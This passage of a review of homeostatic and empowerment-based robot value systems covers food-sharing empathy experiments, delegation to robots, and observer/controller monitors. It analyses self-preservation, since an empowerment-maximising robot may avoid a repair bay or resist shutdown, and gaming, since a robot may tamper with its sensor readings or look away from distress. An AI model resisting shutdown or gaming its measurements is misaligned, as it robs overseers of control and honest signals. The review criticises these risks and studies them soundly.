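Keramati and Gutkin also proved that maximising this reward is the same as minimising deviation from the set point, provided that the robot discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. Comparing two routes from 0.4 to 1 shows why this matters. The direct route passes through 0.6 and 0.8, while the detour first drops to 0.2, then rises to 0.6 and 1.

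Without discounting, the direct route earns 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.36, and the detour earns −0.28 + 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.36. The totals are equal because every rise in drive cancels against a later fall, which leaves only the difference between start and finish. A robot that learned from these totals would have no reason to avoid nearly emptying its battery on the way. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns about 0.34 and the detour about 0.28. The general result is

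total discounted reward = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

for any route that ends at the set point. The starting drive D(H₀) is fixed, so the only way to increase the reward is to reduce the drive along the route.

In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out that when bodily variables affect one another, the best policy may move them further from their set points for a while to bring them closer over the longer term. For example, a robot might let its motors heat up to reach a charger. A robot can also learn to act before a disturbance arrives. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, a cue reliably came before a cooling drug, and the agent learned to raise its temperature on the cue, while its temperature was still normal. An operator who sees a robot's internal state getting worse therefore cannot tell from that alone whether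 the robot is failing or preparing for something.

When a robot has several needs, the exponents determine how they interact. Suppose energy is 0.4 below its set point and charging halves the gap. Under the squared distance, charging is worth 0.12 whatever the robot's temperature. Under the straight-line distance (n = m = 2), it is worth 0.20 at the right temperature but only about 0.14 if the temperature is 0.3 off, so overheating makes charging less attractive. Keramati and Gutkin see the same pattern in animals, where severe hunger suppresses other motives.

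### Empowerment

Some researchers give an agent a reason to act without specifying any bodily need. One of their measures is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will sense later. In information theory this is the capacity of a channel that runs from actions to future sensor readings:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

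Here A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, S is the sensor state that follows, and I(A; S) is the information in bits that they share. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its possible choices. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce.

A robot that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions has five possible outcomes on an open floor, or about 2.3 bits of empowerment. In a corner it has three, or about 1.6 bits. With a flat battery it has one, or zero bits. A slippery floor also reduces empowerment, because different actions may lead to the same place.

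A drive measures the distance from a preferred state and falls to zero when the robot reaches it. Empowerment depends on how many futures the robot can reach and does not rank them, so it has no preferred state. A robot clamped in a repair bay would have close to zero empowerment during the repair, but the repair would reduce a drive that included damage. A robot that maximised empowerment alone would therefore have reason to stay out of the bay, at least if it looked only a short way ahead.

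In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) object that in many such approaches researchers build in the motive, for example by deciding that novelty is good. They suggest starting from the need to stay alive and letting curiosity develop because it helps the agent survive. But somebody still has to specify what staying alive means for a machine.

### Experiments with single agents

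Yoshida tested part of this idea in a simulation published the following year. An agent had one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 0, and it "died" if its energy reached +1 or −1. It lost 0.05 at every step. It could rest or look for food in one of three places, only one of which had food. Choosing that place yielded food nine times out of ten, and each meal added 0.12. The food had a 1% chance of moving at each step. Starting from the set point, the agent would starve in 20 steps if it never ate, or die from too much energy in 15 if it ate at every step.

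Yoshida compared controllers with the same bodily reward. One received only the current energy level as input, and it survived for long only when the food stayed in one place. Another also received its own previous action and had a recurrent layer, a form of memory that carries information from one step to the next. It learned to search when the food moved, and it survived longer. A third, which also received its latest reward as input, learned fastest and soon reached the maximum of 2,000 steps. The reward contained no bonus for exploring, which supports the suggestion that exploration can develop from a bodily need. The simplest controller's failure also shows that a value system can register a robot's worsening condition without giving the robot the means to improve it.

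In *Hedonic quality or reward?* (Lewis and Cañamero, 2016), the agent was a real Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an arena two metres square. It had two needs, energy and hydration, and satisfied them by reaching for red balls ("food") and green balls ("drink"). Each deficit rose by 0.4 points a second, and each "bite" reduced it by 10. A deficit of 100 counted as death. This robot did not learn. It chose what to do by comparing two motivations:

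motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The cue was the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball, and α determined how strongly the sight of a ball affected the robot. Suppose the robot has an energy deficit of 50 with no food in view, and a hydration deficit of 40 with a green ball in view that gives a cue of 1. With α = 0.1, hunger is the stronger motivation, at 50 to 44. With α = 0.6, thirst is stronger, at 64 to 50, and the robot goes to drink even though it needs food more.

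Lewis and Cañamero tried three fixed values of α, and a fourth setting in which a simulated "pleasure hormone" raised α after a successful bite. They ran each setting ten times for up to six minutes. When both resources were plentiful and easy to see, the robot survived every run. They then put a box in the middle of the arena, with food on one side and drink on the other.

| Setting | Deaths in ten runs | Average discomfort (100 = dead) |
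|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 9 | 65.7 |
| α = 0.35 | 2 | 52.8 |
| α = 0.6 | 4 | 50.6 |
| α set by the hormone | 5 | 61.9 |

At α = 0.1 the robot left each resource before it had consumed enough, and it died in nine of ten runs. At 0.6 it was the most comfortable on average, but it died four times, compared with twice at 0.35. Lewis and Cañamero explain that at 0.6 it spent time on its smaller need while the larger one approached the fatal limit. With only ten runs, the difference between two deaths and four could be chance, though the difference between two and nine is unlikely to be. Their explanation is sound either way, because death depends on the larger deficit, while comfort depends on both. An engineer who tuned a robot for average comfort could therefore make it less likely to survive.

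The robot's needs were also numbers in software. Between runs, the experimenters recharged its real battery and let its joints cool, so the Nao could "die of thirst" with plenty of power left. In this respect, its value system was no more tied to a physical body than that of an agent in a computer game. Such agents can still show how much behaviour a few needs can produce. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that an agent trained on homeostasis in the survival game *Crafter* learned to collect food and water, build shelters and attack enemies. The set points specified none of these actions, and designers might not want a real robot to do all of them.

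Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, used motor temperature, a variable that does affect whether the robot can keep working. A four-legged robot's motors heat up under load, and a protective mechanism stops them when they get too hot. Qian and colleagues gave the learning controller the motor temperatures and added rewards that discouraged overheating. Carrying three kilograms, a Unitree A1 robot overheated and stopped after about seven minutes with an ordinary controller, but walked for more than 27 minutes with the temperature-aware one. This is the clearest practical benefit among these experiments, and it came from adding a measure of the robot's physical state to a task that people had set.

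### Where the mechanism breaks

Designers choose the variables, the set points and the shape of the drive. If they don't include water in the housing as a variable, a leak has no effect on the drive until it damages something that is included. Many social robots ignore a drive until it passes an activation level, according to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, and someone has to choose that level too. The variables need not concern the robot's own body. Work such as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) links one agent's drive to another's condition (see the next section). Candia-Rivera concludes that the objectives of such machines are "externally imposed by design" and that their purposes are ultimately metaphorical. A robot's values can therefore be its own in the sense that they depend on its body and vary with its condition, even though it did not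 choose them.

The reward also depends on the sensor readings. Suppose the robot in the worked example has an energy level of 0.4, but a faulty gauge reads 0.9. A meal of 0.2 appears to be worth nothing, so the robot may pass the charger and run flat. If the gauge instead reads 0.1 too low, the robot will charge from 0.9 to 1.1 and register an improvement. Both errors can occur even when the learning algorithm is working perfectly. A robot might also learn to change the reading instead of its body's actual state, such as by holding a temperature sensor against cold metal while the motor stays hot.

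Misjudging the meal has a similar effect. Reviewers for the journal eLife objected to Keramati and Gutkin's theory on the grounds that obesity and drug-taking clearly violate homeostasis. The published paper accounts for overeating by adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the body needs. When the reward is calculated from the squared distance to the set point, the bonus is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal, or to having a gauge that reads too low by the same amount. A bonus of 0.04 on a meal of 0.2 has the same effect as raising the set point from 1 to 1.1. An engineer who saw the robot overcharge could not tell from its behaviour alone whether the cause was the set point, the gauge or the bonus.

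Such a bonus is not always harmful. In another experiment by Lewis and Cañamero, drink was scarce and the robot died in four runs out of ten. It died in only one when drinking released more "pleasure" than the need justified, and in three when eating released the extra pleasure instead. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a distorted value can partly make up for an unbalanced environment. The same distortion could do harm when the environment changes.

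Learning by trial and error can put a robot's body at risk. Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units from the set point and let them move one unit up or down at each step, without knowing in advance which direction was good. On average the agents converged on the set point, but over 1,500 steps at least one strayed as far as 61 units from it. Keramati and Gutkin take this as evidence that the agents avoid extreme states without having to experience them. However, a robot that breaks at 50 units from the set point could still destroy itself while learning, and the reward does not prevent this.

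Needs also compete with one another. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, the social robot Mini kept its well-being at around 90 out of 100 but could not reach 100, because its other needs grew while it attended to one. Better ways of choosing between needs can help. In *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018), a robot managing both temperature and charge did better with a controller that drew on past experience than with a simple threshold.

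Competition between the robot's needs and its assigned task is more serious for the people who sent it. The review *AI-driven quadruped robots* notes that too heavy a penalty on energy use can slow a robot's gait or make it less robust. Candia-Rivera gives a general formula for the trade-off:

reward = task reward − λ × bodily cost

The weight λ determines how much bodily cost counts against the points a task earns. If inspecting the next joint earns 1 point and leaves the pipeline robot with a bodily cost of 0.36, then with λ = 1 the inspection is worth 0.64 and the robot continues. With λ = 5 the total is −0.8, and the robot does better by turning back. Whoever chose λ has decided when the robot will abandon the inspection, even though nobody has told it to do so. The value of λ therefore determines how far people have delegated the choice of goals, though the engineer who sets it may think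 of it as a tuning parameter.

For any fixed λ and any finite bodily cost, a large enough task reward will outweigh the cost, and the robot will severely damage itself to finish the task. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the bodily cost may ensure that success at the task cannot make up for severe internal instability, but the formula does not guarantee this. To guarantee it, designers need a limit that applies however large the reward is.

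## Whether a robot's own values can justify delegating to it

A robot whose values depend on its body has a reason to look after itself. Some researchers expect such a robot to look after people too, and more reliably than a robot that only follows rules. If they are right, its values would be a reason to delegate decisions to it, including decisions its designers did not foresee.

### From vulnerability to care

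Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers design machines around homeostasis and give them soft bodies that can come to harm. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), Damasio among them, built a longer argument on this idea in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot's sensors, motors and controller are parts of the world, so the world can damage them, and some damage is final.
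2. The robot drifts towards such an end unless it acts, so it must keep itself viable. Over a long period, the best way to do this is to keep many possible futures within reach, which Christov-Moore and colleagues measure as empowerment.
3. Other agents can widen or narrow those futures, for example by sharing information or competing for a charger. The robot therefore needs a good causal model of what they can do and how reliable they are.
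4. If the robot's future depends on others, protecting them also protects the robot. Their welfare becomes part of its own interest.
5. This care carries over to new situations, because it rests on a general understanding of causes and not on a rule for one task.

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (2016), starting from how children learn. They list seven abilities a moral robot would need: values grounded in its own body, a period of development among people, social emotions such as shame and pride, learning by watching others, perception of cause and effect, knowledge of what its actions lead to, and an understanding of other agents' goals. In their main example, a robot sees one person hit another. The victim's cry lowers the value the robot assigns to hitting, much as it would if the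 robot had hit the person itself. The robot then becomes less likely to hit anyone and may step in.

Balkenius and colleagues prefer this to rules like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, where a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Such rules assume that the robot perceives every situation correctly, understands the rules and reasons perfectly about consequences. A robot that has learned from experience what a cry of pain means can at least recognise later cries of pain.

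The argument from vulnerability is weakest where it infers that a robot will care about others because it depends on them. A robot searching a collapsed building may depend on an engineer outside to charge its battery and repair its tracks, but a casualty under the rubble can do nothing for it. If the robot protected others only because it needed them, it would have a reason to protect the engineer but not the casualty. Christov-Moore and colleagues limit their claim about cooperation to settings where agents depend on one another enough. They also suggest that a robot may come to treat others as extensions of itself, but this applies to agents that behave reliably and in coordination with it, which an unconscious stranger cannot do.

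The claim about new situations has a related problem, because a better causal model helps a robot see both when helping somebody serves its interests and when it does not. If the robot cares for others only as a means to survive, understanding the world better may make it help more selectively.

### The food-sharing experiments

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested part of the argument using simulations modelled on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest version, one agent (the Possessor) has food, and the other (the Partner) has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy high. An agent with high energy that gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to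 low, and then stays low until it eats. A run ends early if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

The drive of each agent is −ln P\*, where P\* is a number for how desirable its state is. Yoshida and Man set P\* to 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The Possessor learned by homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a fall in drive. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

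D = D(Possessor) + w × D(Partner), with w = 0.5

| Condition | Does the Possessor sense the Partner's energy? | Does its drive include the Partner's? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shared, and runs stayed short |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shared often, and both agents lasted |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Shared more selectively, when the Partner was low, and both agents lasted |

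The pattern follows from the expected changes in drive. When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing the food lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, which counts for half in the coupled drive, a gain of 1.47. The Possessor misses a meal and runs a 10% risk that its own drive will rise by 2.94, an expected rise of 0.29, so sharing is clearly worthwhile. If the Partner's energy is already high, the food only protects it from a 10% risk of a drop, an expected gain of 0.15, so the Possessor does better to eat. An agent that senses the Partner's energy can tell these cases apart, while one that cannot has to pass food often to be safe.

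Without the coupling, the Possessor still loses 0.29 by passing food and gains nothing, whatever it knows about the Partner. In this single-step calculation, feeding a Partner in need brings a net gain whenever w is greater than 0.1, the chance of losing energy after a missed meal. Yoshida and Man chose w and put it into the drive themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a robot with needs will care for another if its designers make the other's need count as its own, but it does not show that care develops out of vulnerability.

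This version also does not test whether dependence leads to care, because the Possessor never needs the Partner. An uncoupled Possessor that eats at every step keeps its drive constant and gets a reward of zero, so it loses nothing when the Partner starves and the run ends.

A two-dimensional version comes closer. Both agents can move, fetch food and pass it on, and at each step each has a 0.05% chance of an accident that immobilises it. An immobilised agent dies after about 300 steps unless the other feeds it. Each agent may therefore need the other later, yet they learned to help only when their drives were coupled. Yoshida and Man illustrate the helping with a run in which one agent fetched food, returned to its immobile partner and got it moving again.

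This counts against the idea that mutual dependence is enough, but not decisively. The agents discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 300 steps away counted for only about 5% of its value. The chance of an accident in the next 100 steps was also about 5%. Christov-Moore and colleagues base their argument on agents that look far ahead, so a fairer test would need a longer horizon or more frequent accidents.

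Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a "pet" move more, although nobody had given it the goal of helping. The agent maximised the variety of its future actions and states. Here too, the designers had made the other's condition part of what the agent maximised, because they included the pet's states in the agent's representation, so a more mobile pet meant more variety.

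### Reading another agent's needs

In these first experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level. A robot cannot directly measure a person's pain, so Yoshida and Man also tried a version in which the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy. Each agent displayed an "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same decoding to the Partner's expressions.

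They tested this in a small grid world where the Possessor had to carry food to the Partner. An unfed agent takes about 333 steps to starve from its set point. When the Possessor's drive did not include the Partner's, average run lengths were between 295 and 368 steps, so the Partner probably got little or no food. With the drives coupled and a trained decoder, the averages were between about 2,100 and 2,800 steps.

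The method works because both agents have the same expression network. Two robots of the same model might meet this condition, but a robot and a person do not. A robot cannot learn what a grimace means by monitoring its own battery. It would have to learn about human distress from other data, and it could misread that distress in ways it could not detect by monitoring its own body.

Yoshida and Man were surprised by how long runs in the grid world lasted when they left the decoder untrained, so that it turned expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers. The runs still averaged between about 1,100 and 1,600 steps, though with wide variation, and they could not fully explain why. An observer who saw the Possessor carrying food to the Partner might think that it was responding to the Partner's need, when it was responding to a number that did not measure that need.

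### Shutdown and sacrifice

Valuing one's own persistence is different from conforming to human goals. Page notes that a system can fit human goals well without valuing anything itself. A robot could also value its own persistence without conforming to human goals, which matters most when people want to switch it off.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. In their framework, this motive to resist follows almost directly from the definitions. A terminal state is one in which no action makes any difference, so it has zero empowerment. They judge whether a state is terminal from the agent's own position, so a robot without power is in a terminal state even if a technician can restart it the next morning. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

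By the equation in the previous section, however, a robot that learns from falls in drive gets a total discounted reward equal to its starting drive minus a penalty for all its later drive. At the set point its starting drive is zero, so its best possible total is zero. It would also get zero if somebody switched it off, so it has no reason to resist. But if its battery is nearly empty, a shutdown would stop it from earning the reward for recharging. Whether the robot has a reason to resist thus depends on the formula its designers chose, any extra penalty they attached to "death", and the charge in its battery, none of which a stop button should depend on.

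Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous than vulnerable ones, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. The first claim may be right for very capable systems, but it is little help to the operator of an inspection robot, who can choose a machine with neither great power nor a drive to persist. The second claim is a hypothesis, and they offer no experiment that supports it.

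Sacrifice raises a similar difficulty. When both agents in the food-sharing experiment are low on energy, eating lowers the Possessor's coupled drive by 2.94 and passing the food lowers it by only 1.47, so the Possessor eats first. It would feed the Partner first only if w were greater than 1. A rescue service would want its robot to value a person's life far above its own motors, which requires an enormous w. The robot's own vulnerability would then have almost no influence on the decision, and its willingness to help would come from a number that engineers chose, much like a rule.

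### Values that change with learning

A robot's values may change after its designers set them, even if they were well chosen. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent flexible enough to adapt can also change for the worse. Balkenius and colleagues accept that the morality a robot acquires will depend on "where it spends its formative years". They cite an experiment in which children who had watched somebody attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A robot that learned by watching could similarly pick up bad habits at a site where workers skip safety checks.

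They answer that the robot would still be moral in the sense that it acts consistently with its own appraisals. They distinguish this from doing what is ultimately right, which they say philosophers are still discussing. Consistency helps an operator predict what the robot will do, but it does not justify letting a robot with bad appraisals make decisions.

Designers could fix the set points and the coupling weight and let the robot learn only skills. That would remove one source of change, but the readings that feed the value system could still go wrong. If a robot's drive includes an estimate of somebody's distress, it can lower that estimate by helping the person or by turning its camera away. Visible reactions can also mislead it. An unconscious casualty shows no distress, and a conscious one may scream when the robot lifts a beam off a broken leg. Balkenius and colleagues partly address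 this by requiring the robot to learn the consequences of actions as well as the immediate reactions to them. But a robot needs experience to learn that lifting the beam helps, and it would see few real rescues.

Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a different safeguard. They argue that an agent that has learned how hard some changes are to undo should avoid drastic and irreversible actions. That could make a robot more careful about driving off a ledge. However, it learns to avoid only changes that reduce its own future options, and crushing a stranger's hand might not reduce them.

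### What good behaviour leaves open

Passing every trial would not establish that a robot has the values its behaviour suggests, as the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). This holds even if the robot shares its battery, steps aside for people and stops when an operator tells it to. Observers can check behavioural properties from a system's inputs and outputs, but behaviour alone generally cannot establish cognitive properties, which concern what the system knows and how it uses norms and values to decide.

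One of Sifakis's examples is an agent that runs a red light. It may not know the rule, or it may know the rule and give priority to something else. Sifakis writes the second case as

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

which means that agent x performs action a while its own store of knowledge represents a as forbidden. To find out whether this is true, an investigator needs access to that store or good grounds for inferring what is in it. Good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, since a car may stop at a red light because it represents the rule or because it has learned to copy the car in front.

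The difference matters when conditions change. When human drivers pass a driving test, examiners assume that they understand traffic rules, have a model of the world and can judge situations that the test did not include. Sifakis argues that we cannot assume this of an AI system with the same score. In simulated trials, some driving systems handled a difficult scenario and then failed an easier one, so success in hard cases does not guarantee success elsewhere. This bears on the argument from vulnerability, according to which care will carry over to new situations.

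Sifakis's point applies most strongly to a single overall score. The Possessors with affective and full empathy both kept their Partners alive, so run length alone would not show which one responded to need. Yoshida and Man could tell them apart by counting how often each passed food when its Partner was low on energy. Experiments that vary one condition at a time can therefore support conclusions about what information a controller uses, at least within the range of conditions tested.

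Engineers can also inspect an explicit drive. They can log its level, change the coupling weight and observe the effect, which is harder with a value that is only implicit in a large network. But the drive only scores outcomes. A separate learned network chooses the actions, and it may have learned to lower the drive in a way nobody intended.

Sifakis also warns against treating a hard limit as evidence of good values. If an external mechanism stops a robot from entering a room with people in it, this does not show that the robot recognises the prohibition. Sifakis accepts that such mechanisms can be useful for safety. An operator who only needs the robot to stay out of the room can rely on the mechanism without knowing whether the robot understands the prohibition. The mechanism is not enough if the operator wants the robot to judge for itself which rooms to avoid.

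Sifakis and the advocates of vulnerable robots agree that people trust one another partly because each has something to lose. Christov-Moore and colleagues want to give machines something to lose as well. Sifakis doubts that this would be comparable, because even an extremely high penalty for killing somebody would not make a machine suffer the consequences as a person would. He concludes that responsibility must stay with people.

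### Robots that predict consequences

A robot can also protect others without any needs of its own. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that ran while the robot moved. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the engine intercepts the robot's normal choice of action, simulates every available action and passes the predicted outcomes to a layer that evaluates them. If a nearby human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action that left the human in the least danger.

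A second robot, standing in for the human, headed for a virtual hole that it could not detect. The first robot left its own route and moved into the second robot's path, triggering the second robot's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. This worked in every run. The first robot risked a collision to protect another robot, although it had no drive and no stake in the outcome.

The researchers then added another robot to act as a second human, also heading for the hole. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It usually had time to save one, but Winfield explains in a blog post about the trials that it sometimes started towards one robot, detected the other, changed course and reached neither in time. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers,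 should write such a rule.

The Nao robot in the previous section failed in a similar way when it left its food and drink too early. It acted on its own simulated needs and the other robot acted on a rule about human safety, but both switched too readily between two aims. Grounding values in a body does not cure this fault. A rule to finish one rescue before starting another might cure it, though somebody would still have to decide whom to save first.

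Winfield later helped to show how easily such a mechanism can serve the opposite purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two Nao robots and two buttons on the floor, one correct and one incorrect. One Nao played a human who did not know which was which. The other knew, and about once a second it predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It scored the outcome for each party by

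q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the party's final distance in metres from the incorrect button. Ending up on the incorrect button scores about 0.08, and ending up a metre or more away scores nearly 1. A single line of code then determined what the robot did with these scores:

| Value that the robot maximised | What it did |
|---|---|
| The human's score | Pointed out the correct button when the human headed for the incorrect one |
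| Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Minus the human's score | Pointed to the incorrect button when the human headed for the correct one |

The ability to predict what a person will do, and what would be good for them, can be used to help or to harm. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server before operating, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse requires laws and regulation as well as engineering.

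Coupled drives have the same weakness. If somebody changes w in the food-sharing formula from 0.5 to 0, the Possessor has no reason to help. At −0.5, its drive falls when the Partner goes hungry. Giving the robot bodily needs of its own doesn't prevent this, because its concern for others still depends on a number that people can change.

### Written rules for robots

Rules in ordinary language are the most direct way to supply values from outside. Earlier robots could not connect an abstract rule with what they saw, a problem that Balkenius and colleagues describe. Models that process both text and images have made such rules more practical. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind used such models to generate undesirable situations and derive sets of rules against them, which they call constitutions. An automatic procedure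 then amended the rules, including rules that people had written, which could bring a model's answers closer to the desired ones on a test called ASIMOV.

The amendments tended to make the rules more general. A general rule covers more situations, but the robot has to interpret more to apply it, and interpretation is where Balkenius and colleagues expected rules to fail.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes a second version of the test, which used text, images and video and drew its scenarios from hospital injury reports and operational safety constraints. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, the test revealed three weaknesses. Models understood danger better in text than in video, small models that run on the robot did worse than large ones in the cloud, and no model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's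 body.

In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released newer robot models and a test of whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that one of these models stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and restarted it only when the area was clear. This behaviour is useful, but the test has the limits that Sifakis describes. *ARC* calls such testing necessary but insufficient, because it does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

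Embodied values are most useful when the difficulty lies in the limits of a particular body. A written rule can prohibit a robot from overloading its motors, but a robot whose controller takes account of motor temperature, like the quadruped in the previous section, can respond before they overheat. Motor temperature does not indicate, however, whether a child is standing behind a door. Written rules and models trained on human injuries can at least represent that danger, even if they sometimes miss it.

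### Which decisions to leave to such a robot

An embodied value system gives a reason to delegate when a decision depends on the robot's condition, the operator wants that condition to stay good, and the robot has better information about it than the operator. The pipeline robot could decide when to slow down to cool its motors, which of two equally safe routes strains it less, and when to recharge so that it can finish the job. In each case the robot chooses how to pursue a goal that people set. A wrong choice usually wastes some time or damages the robot, and the operator can compare its decisions with its logs.

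The food-sharing results suggest that robots of the same model that share a power supply could decide among themselves which should charge first. They can transmit their battery levels instead of guessing them from expressions, and their owner loses little if one robot is slightly too generous to another. Designers would still have to choose the coupling weight and test it on real machines, since all the sharing so far has happened in simulation.

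The case for delegating to a robot because of its own values is much weaker when its interests and a person's may differ. Its needs give it no reliable reason to accept a shutdown, to destroy itself in a rescue or to protect somebody who can do nothing for it. Designers can add such reasons through a coupling weight or a rule, but then the operator is relying on the designers' choice and on the evidence that it works. The robot's needs also do not settle which of two casualties it should reach first. Winfield's team recognised this and left the question to ethicists.

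Abandoning an inspection to avoid damage is an intermediate case. The owner may want to save an expensive machine, but may need the result urgently enough to risk losing it. The robot can measure the strain on its motors, but the value of the result depends on facts outside its body, such as whether gas is leaking near a town. The owner can let the robot turn back at a stated level of strain on routine trips and make the decision themselves in an emergency. Either way, the stop command and the limits that protect people have to work whatever the robot is driven to do, for example through a separate monitor that can take over control.

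## Keeping a robot within safe bounds while it runs

A monitor can keep a robot within bounds by detecting that the robot is approaching a forbidden state while there is still time to prevent it from getting there. The monitor does not have to predict everything the robot will do, which makes it useful for self-organising robots. However, people first have to decide which states to forbid. The states and conditions in which they permit a robot to act make up its operating envelope.

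### Acceptable, recoverable and harmful states

In a lecture in March 2008, the computer scientist Hartmut Schmeck sorted a system's states by how well it performs in them and whether it can recover. In the target space, the system does exactly what its user wants. The acceptance space also includes states that are good enough. The survival space adds states that are not good enough, but from which control actions can return the system to an acceptable state. Outside the survival space, the system has defects that nobody can repair.

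For the pipeline robot, the target might be two metres above the pipe and the acceptable range one to four metres. If a current sweeps the robot 30 metres off course, it is still in the survival space as long as its battery has enough charge for the return, but it is outside that space if it is stuck under a ledge with a flat battery. Schmeck calls a system adaptive if it returns to acceptable states by itself after a disturbance, and adaptable if it needs outside control to do so.

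Safety is a stricter requirement than adaptivity. *Trustworthy Organic Computing Systems* (Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues, 2010) defines a safe system as one that cannot enter a state, or produce an output, that may harm its users, itself or its surroundings. A robot that hits a diver and then resumes its course is adaptive but not safe. Engineers have developed different mechanisms for steering a robot back to acceptable states and for keeping it out of harmful ones.

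### How an observer/controller steers a swarm

The observer/controller architecture is mainly a way of steering. It adds a layer to a system that can already run without it, so if the layer fails, the robots carry on, though perhaps badly. Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. The observer samples raw data, such as each robot's position and heading, and stores them in a log.
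2. It derives further quantities from them, such as speed from successive positions.
3. It condenses these into a few numbers that describe the whole group, and it may also estimate how they will develop.
4. The controller looks for a rule that fits these numbers. Each rule pairs a situation with an action and has a score for how well that action has worked.
5. The controller waits for the action to take effect, then updates the score.

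If no rule fits, a second level of the controller can generate new rules and try them in a simulation before the real system uses them.

Condensing a swarm into a few numbers is the difficult step. Richter uses entropy, a measure of disorder from information theory. Suppose an arena has four equal strips, and pⱼ is the share of the robots in strip j. The entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

It has its highest value, Hmax, when the robots are spread evenly. The relative emergence, e = (Hmax − H) / Hmax, runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 when all the robots are in one strip. With eight robots, the values are:

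| Robots in each strip | Entropy (bits) | Relative emergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows have the same value, although the robots form one large crowd in one and two separate crowds in the other. Richter acknowledges this ambiguity. The number measures order, so someone still has to find out which kinds of order are dangerous.

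When the observer detects a problem, the controller can change the robots' local rules, the group's structure or the surroundings. For example, if too many of the shelter robots gathered in one place, the controller could make them more likely to leave, shorten the range at which they sense one another, or close the shelter.

Richter tested the architecture on a simulated swarm of 40 agents modelled on hens in a crowded cage. Healthy hens chase and peck a wounded one, other hens follow the chasers, and a dense cluster forms around the victim. This clustering is an unwelcome emergent behaviour. When the emergence values for the hens' positions and headings passed certain thresholds, the controller made a noise at the centre of the flock that scattered the hens. The noise could rescue hens, but it also weakened them and could kill them.

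Without noise, an average of 336 hens died in 10,000 time steps, with a new hen replacing each dead one. The next table shows the deaths when the controller used noise of two intensities and Richter varied the threshold for crowding along one side of the cage.

| Threshold | Deaths with moderate noise (intensity 20) | Deaths with loud noise (intensity 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 179 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 177 | 91 |
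| 0.3 | 169 | 215 |
| 0.4 | 223 | 312 |
| 0.5 | 241 | 341 |
| 0.6 | 241 | 351 |

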